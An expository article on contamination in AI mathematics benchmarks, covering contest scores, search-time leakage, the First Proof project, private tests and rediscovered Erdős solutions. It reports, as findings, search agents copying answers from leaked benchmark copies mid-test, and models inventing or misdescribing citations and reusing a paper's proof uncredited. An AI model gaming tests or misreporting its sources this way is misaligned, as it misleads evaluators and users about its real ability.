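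Epoch AI instead corrects for difficulty by combining two sets of expert ratings to put problems from different contests on one scale. This scale does not depend on who entered a contest in a given year, but it still measures how hard the problems are for people.

Scores on new contests have since risen so far that these contests can barely separate the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both the AIME and HMMT of February 2026. It scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad had scored just under 5% on that year's problems. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after all three contests, so its release date alone does not prove that the problems were new to it.

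The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2026 gives cleaner evidence. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got a perfect score. The best AI result in 2025 was 35 points out of 42. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Наздогнав людей* (2026) that companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. A model that can do this can do well on an olympiad without having seen solutions to the same problems, although it will have trained on many similar ones.

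When many models score lower on new problems, one model's perfect score does not rule out that those problems are harder. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on three years of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, partly to check for contamination. The organisers released the 2026 problems after the tested models' training, and many models did worst on them. Gemini 4 Argon scored 100%, which Vals AI cites as evidence that the newest problems are within reach. But those problems could still be harder for weaker models, so the drops in their scores could come from difficulty, contamination or both.

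### New questions every month

MathArena has retired its contest tests because of high scores and possible contamination, and now takes questions from new research papers. For ArXivMath, one of its benchmarks, a language model reads recent mathematics papers and turns suitable results into questions with a single answer. A second check looks for hints and missing assumptions, and a person then reviews each question. The researchers aim to publish a new edition every month and retire each one after three months.

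Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent". Scores on ArXivMath also correlate strongly (0.95) with scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark with mostly private problems. Leaks that greatly helped only some models on ArXivMath should lower this correlation, but a leak that helped every model by a similar amount would not.

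Single models can still show drops that look suspicious:

| Model | September edition | October edition | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 45.7% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 45.3% | 38.3% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 83.0% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 79.8% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 90.4% | 1.1 |

Kimi's drop is 11.5 points larger than DeepSeek's. But based on the published ranges, this difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so it could easily be chance. Picking the largest of five drops also makes a large difference more likely. These scores are therefore no evidence that Kimi had seen the September answers.

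### Whether the cutoff can be trusted

All of these comparisons require knowing the model's training cutoff. Developers don't always publish it, and outsiders then have to use the release date instead. A model released before a contest cannot have trained on its problems, unless the developer later updated the model under the same name. MathArena marks every model released after the contest. It considers an unannounced update before its tests very unlikely, because training on new material takes longer than the few days it needs to run them.

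A published cutoff may also apply only to pre-training. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had trained on a small amount of data from after its cutoff, and Roberts and colleagues suspect the same of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They suggest this as one reason its success on later Codeforces problems may still have depended slightly on how often a problem appeared on GitHub. If some later solutions leak into training, the model's score on problems from after the cutoff rises, and the drop from its earlier score gets smaller. A wrong cutoff is therefore more likely to hide contamination than to falsely suggest it.

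Developers often use contest problems in post-training because a program can check their short answers. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes a test of 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026. Fifty-three of them overlapped with DAPO, a training set of mathematics problems, and two more with the validation data. Removing these left only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023. A model whose pre-training cutoff came before those two years could still have been trained on nearly all of their problems.

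Even when the dates are accurate, a test made of new problems guards against contamination only until models are trained on later data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, points out that the 2025 AIME reduces this risk only for models whose training data ends before the contest. The contest took place in February 2025, so a model with a 2026 cutoff may have seen the problems in training.

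### The AIME question on Quora

A new problem can also have an old solution. The first question of the 2025 AIME asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. The only divisors of 56 that are large enough are 28 and 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. A page on Quora, a question-and-answer site, already asked in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Anyone who had read a solution there would only have had to translate the contest question into this form and add up the bases.

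Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to look for more cases. They found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of the AIME matches were on the mathematics forum Stack Exchange. They judged that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results.

These eight problems can't account for the strongest models' high scores. GPT-5 scored 95%, an average of 28.5 of the 30 AIME problems over four attempts. Even if it solved all eight only because of old web pages, it still solved at least 20.5 of the other 22, or 93%. The case is less clear for weak models. The smallest of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models scored 20%, the equivalent of six problems, so old solutions could in principle account for its entire score. But weak models would be expected to solve mainly the easier problems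 anyway.

Earlier models' results suggest that having pages with similar problems on the web was not enough for a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not write out long reasoning before answering, scored 3.3%, the equivalent of one problem, although eight had similar versions online. Those pages may have been missing from its training data, or it may have trained on them without learning anything useful. Reasoning training might help later models make better use of similar pages, so these scores don't rule out some benefit.

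Research questions have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model appeared to have avoided much of the intended work on one problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. MathArena tries to exclude such questions by having a language model check whether earlier work already gives the answer, but this check can miss papers, just as a web search can.

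Another approach is to choose questions on which the older literature is wrong. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark asks models to prove claims that a recent paper has refuted, so a model that relies on older sources is more likely to fail. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol both false claims and the corresponding true ones, and collected 212 answers. The model judged a false claim true or a true claim false in only four answers, all on the same question, and each time it cited a supposed theorem from 1996 that the new paper had disproved. One would expect this kind of mistake from a model that had not seen the new paper.

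### When the model can search the web

A training cutoff limits what a model can learn before a test, but not what it can find during the test if it can browse the web. A solution posted that morning may already be in the search results. This problem, called search-time contamination, can affect both old and new benchmarks, and it does not show up in the training data.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that provides training data and tests models, measured it in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They gave three search agents from Perplexity the questions from Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (the graduate-level science questions). They checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The table gives the percentage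 of attempts in which this happened.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| SimpleQA | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GPQA | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset and gave the dataset's answer instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was about 20 points higher on the questions for which it had retrieved a copy. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, which is much better evidence than the original gap that the copies had helped.

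A 15-point gain on 3.4% of the questions raises the score on the whole benchmark by only about half a point. That rarely matters, but Han and colleagues note that it can when leading models have similar scores. OpenAI's o3 was only 2.2 points ahead of its smaller o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam.

Han and colleagues detected copies only by looking for certain strings in web addresses, such as "hle" for Humanity's Last Exam. This misses copies on other sites and could flag an unrelated dataset, such as one with "athlete" in its name. They therefore also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, but still well above those with no search. Some of the gain from unrestricted search thus seems to have come from pages that appeared after the benchmarks, which may include legitimate new information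 as well as copied answers. The date filter may also have let some newer pages through, because it relies on information about each page that is sometimes missing.

The study mainly covers one company's agents. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, perhaps because their search tools could not read its dataset previews. Anthropic has separately found that a model obtained answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, while taking it.

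The most direct way to stop a model from looking up a solution is to cut off its internet access. MathArena and Vals AI let models run programs but not browse the web, because a search could find the source papers and published contest solutions. This makes the test less like real research, in which mathematicians look things up. Testers who want to allow searching can block known copies and read the agent's logs afterwards, but blocking one site is not enough. Han and colleagues found that people had re-uploaded restricted benchmarks and removed the marker strings meant to identify them.

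## Using solved problems that have not been published

Contest problems stay new only until the organisers post the solutions, and an older version may be online even on the day of the contest, as with the AIME question on Quora. Researchers can avoid much of this by getting problems from people who have solved them but not yet published the solutions. Mathematicians often have such problems, because they may prove several smaller results that a paper depends on months before they post anything.

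If the author has kept the solution private, a model cannot have trained on it or find it by searching. The author's proof also shows that the problem can be solved and gives graders something to check an answer against. An open problem has no such proof, so a model may fail because nobody could solve it.

The control covers only the author's own solution, though. Someone else may have published the same result in different terms, or a proof that is easy to adapt. The author may also have leaked the problem by discussing it with a chatbot.

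### How First Proof works

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, set three batches of ten problems in 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain that they started the project because AI systems search the literature so well that it has become hard to tell whether a system solved a problem or found the solution. They therefore wanted questions that a mathematician had met in their own research and had since answered, and whose answers had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. Most of the first ten problems were lemmas from larger works.

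On 5 February the organisers published the questions and posted the answers in encrypted form, so web crawlers could not collect a readable solution and the organisers could not change an answer after seeing what the models wrote. Anyone could try the questions with any system before the organisers released the answers late on 13 February.

Before choosing the questions, the organisers had tested about 20 candidates on models from Google and OpenAI. They kept a question only if testing did not turn up an earlier answer unknown to the authors. Testing also gave the two companies the questions. The organisers switched off the option to share their chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the organisers read the terms, both companies could keep some chats longer, and Google could keep chats read by a human reviewer for up to three years. The organisers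 tried throughout to keep the answers private, so a leak would mainly have exposed the questions.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe stricter rules for the next round. They asked problem authors not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under Zero Data Retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing a request under this arrangement. The problem authors also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Each wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. An expert then checked each human solution.

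Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were again about 20 candidate problems. In April, the problems' authors gave their own problems to several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The authors could not test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available with Zero Data Retention, but it turned out to be the main model in the three systems that did best.

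In the February round, nobody could check how much help the models had received. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that it was sometimes hard to tell the AI's work from that of the mathematicians guiding it. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts to present.

From the second batch on, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had to be code that calls publicly available models. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human input. For the second batch, the organisers ran each system on a fresh rented computer and published its code and logs afterwards.

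About 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written which. Two or three of them refereed each solution. In the second batch, a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that someone in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. Poor writing and missing citations could not by themselves make a correct solution fail.

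| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone | The organisers | The organisers |
| Human help | Possible | None during the run | None during the run |
| Grading | Informal discussion | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| Best score | 2 of 10, in the organisers' own tests | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

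### From two problems to nine

The public models that the organisers tried in February wrote confident proofs for all ten problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the proofs for the ninth and tenth were correct. OpenAI worked on the problems for a week with unreleased models and feedback from mathematicians. It believed that six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of those six.

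In June, the best system was ProofCouncil, built by a team led from ETH Zurich. It is a harness, a program that calls AI models many times and has them check each other's work. It gave passing answers to six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, each gave passing answers to five, and a harness from Princeton gave one.

Accounts differ on ProofCouncil's score. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports six. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports six or seven, explaining that some answers were borderline. First Proof's October announcement (2026) implies seven, because it credits ProofCouncil with nine correct answers, two more than in the previous batch.

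In the published decisions, ProofCouncil passed six problems (1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9). No referee recommended a pass on problems 4, 8 or 10. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers continued past its time limit. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that it would otherwise have received the top rating on that problem, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. The figure of seven therefore probably includes problem 6.

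One of the six passes was for a partial answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil settled this for only some values of p, and the problem's authors had not settled it completely either.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems that the organisers tested in October. This time each solution received a correctness score between −1 and 1 and counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Negative scores gave systems a reason to submit nothing rather than a wrong proof.

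| System | Main model or models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (submitted five solutions) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. The whole run cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, both much less than in June.

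The top three systems could search the web. The authors' solutions were not online, but related papers were, so the systems could have succeeded partly by finding those papers during the test. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a system called Ansatz that attempted the same problems without web access. Ansatz used GPT-6 Astra, which the organisers had tested before they released the solutions. It solved eight problems within a time limit and a ninth when the researchers let it continue. A language model compared its conclusions with the published answers, and no referee read the proofs, so this result is less certain than ProofCouncil's. It still suggests that a system could score highly without searching the web.

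Ansatz also passed all ten June problems by the researchers' own criterion, which again counted a partial answer to problem 3 as a pass. The run was in September, three months after the solutions were published, and used a newer model than those tested in June. A batch can serve as a test of unpublished problems only until its solutions come out. Web access was off in the September run, but the model may have been trained on the solutions.

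### How much ten problems can show

ProofCouncil's six passes in June do not mean that it could solve 60% of all problems of this kind. Another ten problems might have given four passes or eight. To see which success rates fit the result, suppose that the system solves each problem with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least six successes in ten is then:

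P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 10

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k problems the system solves. If p is 26%, the probability of six or more successes is about 2.5%, so six successes would be very surprising at any lower rate. If p is 88%, the probability of six or fewer successes is also about 2.5%. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 26% to 88%, which is a 95% confidence interval.

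For nine successes in ten, the range is about 55% to 99.7%, which overlaps widely with the range for June, so the rise from six to nine could partly be luck. If the 15 successes had fallen at random among the 20 problems, at least nine would have been in the October batch about 15% of the time. The organisers also did not match the two batches for difficulty, so the October problems may have been easier or harder. But real improvement is the more likely explanation. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems in June and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved seven in October, and several other tests show large gains over the same period.

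The gap between ProofCouncil and Humanize is very unlikely to be luck. Both systems worked on the same ten problems, and ProofCouncil solved nine that Humanize did not. If each system had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those nine, ProofCouncil would have had a 1 in 512 chance of solving them all.

In such a small test, doubts about a single problem can also change the score noticeably. ProofCouncil's score would have fallen from 60% to 56% if the referees had found one of its six June solutions already in print and excluded that problem. In February, both correct proofs were for problems with close precedents in the literature. Without those two problems, the organisers' tests would have had no successes in eight.

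More problems would help, but they are hard to produce and referee. Measuring a success rate near 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 problems, or 37 batches of this size. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each batch since June has needed about 30 referees.

The range also doesn't account for how the organisers chose the problems. For the second batch, they wanted problems that a standard approach could not solve, and they used the AI pre-tests to check for this. A system would therefore probably do better on a random sample of mathematicians' unpublished lemmas than on these ten.

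### What got past the controls

The organisers found several earlier texts that could have helped the models. The most direct was a very short sketch of the proof for the first problem of the February batch, set by Martin Hairer. The problem was to decide whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory stays essentially the same after a smooth shift, and it does not. Hairer had posted the sketch in a note on his homepage some time earlier, and a copy survived in a web archive.

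ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had encountered the note, either in its training data or through a search during the test. Its answer quoted the result and wrongly stated that the note contained a detailed proof. In other attempts, the models started from a false premise and reached the opposite conclusion. Howlett reports that none of them filled in the sketch, so in this case the leaked outline did not lead to a correct proof. Quoting the note would have been enough to answer a yes-or-no question, so asking for a full proof made the test much less sensitive to this leak.

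The ninth problem, set by Joe Kileel, concerns relations between four-dimensional arrays of numbers. Howlett writes that a nearly identical proof already existed. Kileel says more precisely that he and two colleagues had published the corresponding theorem for three-dimensional arrays in 2024, and that a model that found and understood that paper would have had a head start. The model that gave the best AI answer had been told not to search the web. Its answer used the same equations as Kileel's solution but gave a different proof that they worked. The model may have adapted the 2024 paper from memory, but it did not simply copy Kileel's unpublished proof.

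The tenth problem asks for a fast way to solve a large system of equations. The model's method was better than the one prepared by Tammy Kolda, who set the problem. She then searched for the method's main idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited. The pre-tests had not revealed this paper, and Kolda could find it only because she had learned from the model's answer what to search for.

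In the second batch, the pre-tests caught two unsuitable candidates. A model immediately reduced one to a known result. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it. Specialists had proposed both problems believing they were new, so an AI search is a useful addition to the author's own knowledge.

The pre-tests also let through a problem close to published work. Richard Schwartz had recently solved an old question about Möbius bands, the loops you get by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with triangles that can stretch and shrink, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit. His published theorem does not apply to this version, so a solver has to find a new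 proof or adapt the old one.

In his advance statement, Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who did not might need years. None of the models in the pre-tests solved it. In the actual test, three of the four systems did, and all three adapted his argument for the lower limit to the new setting. ProofCouncil followed the paper almost line by line in places, using the same terms and point labels, but never cited it. To prove the other half, that ratios just above √3 are possible, ProofCouncil found a construction with six triangles that surprised the referees.

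Nobody had published a solution to this exact problem, so it met First Proof's rules. But the paper contained the main insight, and Spiesberger and colleagues, who studied reworded problems in Olmo 3's training data, would probably count it as a semantic duplicate. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. The solutions to Schwartz's problem fall between these two. They show that the systems could recognize a relevant proof and rework it, which is useful in research, but they are poor evidence that the systems could have found the central idea.

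Other June results are much better evidence of that. Problem 5 is whether a heat equation with random disturbances can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The authors needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil found a different proof with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees gave it the top rating. The proof used a published technique, but ProofCouncil did not copy the authors' solution. A proof that differs from every known one is good evidence even if the original solution leaked.

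A model may also cite an earlier solution that does not exist. Problem 4 came from an unpublished paper that Larry Guth had worked on as a postdoctoral researcher, and no system made much progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a theorem that was nearly identical to what it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's published papers, which contains no such theorem. Anyone who trusted the citation would have concluded that the problem was contaminated.

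In Castelvecchi's article, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, observes that the problems no system solved tended to be further from the existing literature. The models may depend on having a similar proof to work from. But such problems may also be harder for everyone, because people have developed fewer tools for them. Ten problems are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Benchmarks that stay private

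First Proof publishes its problems after each batch, so anyone can examine them, but the organisers need new ones every time. Other test makers keep their problems private and reuse them. The best-known example is Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Besides separate sets of open problems, it has several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. The answer to each of these is a number or a formula, so a program can grade it. This makes a large test practical, but a model can get the right answer with a faulty argument, or by quoting a result it cannot prove, as ChatGPT 5.2 Pro did with Hairer's note.

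An AI developer may have access to a benchmark described as private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and First Proof's organisers reported in early 2026 that 12 of its example problems were public, Epoch AI had all the solutions, and OpenAI had some of the problems with their solutions. They also noted that the form of FrontierMath's answers is well suited to reinforcement learning.

Access alone does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it could still affect the scores indirectly, for example if the company used the problems to choose between versions of a model. One check is to compare its models' scores on the problems it holds with their scores on the rest. As in a matched test, the scores of other developers' models would show whether the two sets are equally hard. If only OpenAI's models did better on the problems it holds, that would suggest an unfair advantage.

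As with GSM1k, private problems also reach other developers when testers run models on those developers' servers. Zero Data Retention reduces this risk if the developer keeps its promise not to store the data, but it may not be available for the model testers most want to try, as First Proof found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

Keeping a test private does not seem to make it useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 study, found that private tests saturate as fast as public ones. A test is saturated when the best models score so similarly, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. The finding suggests that most of the rise in scores comes from things that also help on private tests, such as more capable models or practice on similar problems. If leaked answers were the main reason, public tests should saturate sooner.

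But the finding does not show that leaks are harmless. A leak could raise one model's score by ten points without changing when the test saturates. Some private tests may also have leaked, which would make them behave more like public ones. And test makers do not choose at random which tests to keep private, so if private tests tend to contain a different kind of problem, that difference could hide a protective effect.

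Models can quickly saturate a test even when its solutions are unpublished. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run programs, answered 98% correctly at a cost of under $3 per problem. If that means 49 out of 50, the 95% range for its true success rate is about 89% to 99.9%, much narrower than for any First Proof result. However, the test had little room left to measure improvement in future models when it appeared.

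A test maker who wants a benchmark to keep distinguishing between the best models therefore needs harder problems more than stricter secrecy. Secrecy still matters for testing whether a model worked out a particular answer or had already seen it.

### Leaks through conversations with AI systems

A result can also reach a developer before publication through its author's everyday use of AI. The First Proof organisers note that mathematicians use AI tools to search the literature, check manuscripts for errors, write code and try out ideas. Each of these can involve pasting unpublished work into a chat. Depending on the service and its settings, the developer may store the chat, let staff review it or train later models on it. A web search would not find the result, and the author might not remember the chat.

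A dispute in biology shows how hard such cases are to settle. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. CNN reported his objection in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

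Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. If both statements are correct, the Copenhagen chats could not have reached the search through training or through the biologists reading them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

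These are two separate objections. One is contamination, meaning that the model or its users had seen the result before. The other is a lack of autonomy, meaning that people did part of the work, which could be true even if no chat had leaked. The two groups may also have found the same system independently. The similarity of the findings does not show which of these explanations is correct.

More detailed records could help show whether the model solved the problem or had already seen the solution. The dates of the chats would show whether they came before the model's training cutoff. Access logs would show whether anyone at Anthropic had opened them. The full instructions to the 950 copies would show how closely people had directed the search. First Proof publishes the systems' logs for a similar reason, which it can do because it runs the tests itself. When a company announces a discovery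 by its own model, most of the relevant records belong to the company.

First Proof's rule against discussing problems with AI systems is a sensible response to this risk, but it applies only to the authors who submit problems. A co-author, student or colleague with a copy of the draft may have pasted it into a chatbot before the submitting author had heard of the test. Organisers could ask submitting authors who else has seen the solution and which AI services those people have used.

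## Using problems listed as unsolved

An author's unpublished solution can still leak through a draft or a chat. An open problem avoids this risk because, if nobody has ever solved it, there is no solution to leak. A model that produces a correct proof therefore cannot have copied it.

A model can't have seen a solution that doesn't exist, but it is hard to know that nobody has solved a problem. People who list it as open know only that they haven't heard of a solution. Someone may have published a solution to the same problem under a different name, or proved the result while working on something else.

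### What "open" means in practice

Much of the evidence comes from erdosproblems.com, a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began the list in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he had found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. By early 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems, with 41% marked as solved.

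*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a working definition of "open" on this site, which is roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. A problem can meet this definition even if no one has seriously tried to solve it. Other lists have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, had to drop a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature.

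A textbook exercise with no printed answer is usually a worse choice. The author normally knows the answer and leaves it out so that students do the work. Students and lecturers also often post solutions on course pages. But a few exercises ask for something the author doesn't know. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes one from a draft of his next volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

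The problem concerns a cube-shaped grid with m points along each side. Three one-way arrows leave each point, one along each axis of the grid, and an arrow that runs off one side comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once, for every m greater than 2. Knuth had solved the case m = 3 and, in the answer to an exercise, asked for a general solution. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16, then gave the question to Claude Opus 4.6. After about an hour, on its 31st exploration, the model found a rule that worked for the odd numbers it tried. Stappers tested the rule for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it works for every odd m greater than 2. Other people soon settled the even case, also with help from AI models.

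Knuth had worked on the problem for several weeks without solving it. Claude's notes make simple recall unlikely, because they describe a series of failed approaches, including one that worked at all but 3(m − 1) of the m³ points. A model recalling a finished construction would have had little need to try these. Still, Knuth had missed a related paper from 2025, which one of his correspondents later found. That paper doesn't solve the problem, but he could also have missed one that did.

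### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. All ten solutions were already in the literature, though some people thought GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different skill from proving theorems. OpenAI's report the following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), covers these ten problems in a chapter on literature search and new results on Erdős problems in a different chapter.

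Google's researchers then measured how often this happens. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent based on Gemini, on all 700 problems that the site still marked as open. Feng and colleagues report how few of the answers survived checking:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
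| Correct for some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

Aletheia found the published solution for five of the nine problems that had earlier solutions. For the other four, it produced its own solution, and people then found an older one. The four apparently new results are modest. Two settle only part of a problem, and a third follows immediately from published theorems.

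Accounts of this split differ because it changed over time. The researchers at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature, again when they showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after they published the paper. Every reduction came from the literature search, not from errors in the mathematics. The figures of four and nine come from the revision of 5 February 2026, and accounts based on the first version give more new solutions. Checking whether a solution was new and addressed the intended problem took longer than any other step.

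The old solutions were easy to miss. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently written without knowledge that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection contest for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers separately found that an example Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. According to Scientific American, mathematicians rarely think a solution to an obscure Erdős problem is worth sending to a journal, and rarely cite one.

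The researchers read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied its four rediscovered solutions directly from the earlier ones. Logs can show what a model looked up during a run, but not what it learned in training. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces what it learned without crediting the source.

Nine problems are only 1.3% of the 700 but 69% of the 13 successes. To see how this can happen, suppose a list has 1,000 problems marked open, 30 of which have a forgotten solution. Suppose also that a model succeeds on half of those 30, because it has seen the solutions or because the problems are easy, and on 1% of the other 970. It then succeeds on 15 problems that were already solved and about 10 that were open. About 60% of its successes are on already solved problems, even though 97% of the list is open.

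Before a literature search, the chance that one of these successes has an earlier solution is 60%, compared with 3% for problems on the whole list. If a search that would find 80% of earlier solutions finds nothing, the chance falls to 23%. Starting from the 3% figure would incorrectly put it below 1%.

A problem can also be easier than it looks because the list misstates it or the model misreads it. Fifty of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers solved a version that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Sometimes the site had miscopied the problem, and for problem 75 the mistake was in Erdős's own paper. More often, Aletheia had misread a technical term because it did not have the site's definitions. Checking a proof by computer can't reveal such a mistake, since the computer checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it was given.

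### How people checked problem 728

The check on problem 728 was unusually thorough. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. The original wording was vague and allowed trivial answers, so a and b must also not be too close to 0 or n. The AI proof shows that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n.

The proof turns this into a question about the middle binomial coefficient C(2m, m), which is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides this coefficient equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in base 2, and 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. The proof counts the values of m that produce too few carries for some relevant prime or have one other problem, and shows that some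 m avoids both.

Kevin Barreto got the argument from GPT-5.2 Pro and used Harmonic's system Aristotle to write it as a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. His first proof, on 4 January 2026, solved only one reading of the problem. Users of the site's forum then agreed on what Erdős had probably meant, and by 6 January the two systems had proved that version too.

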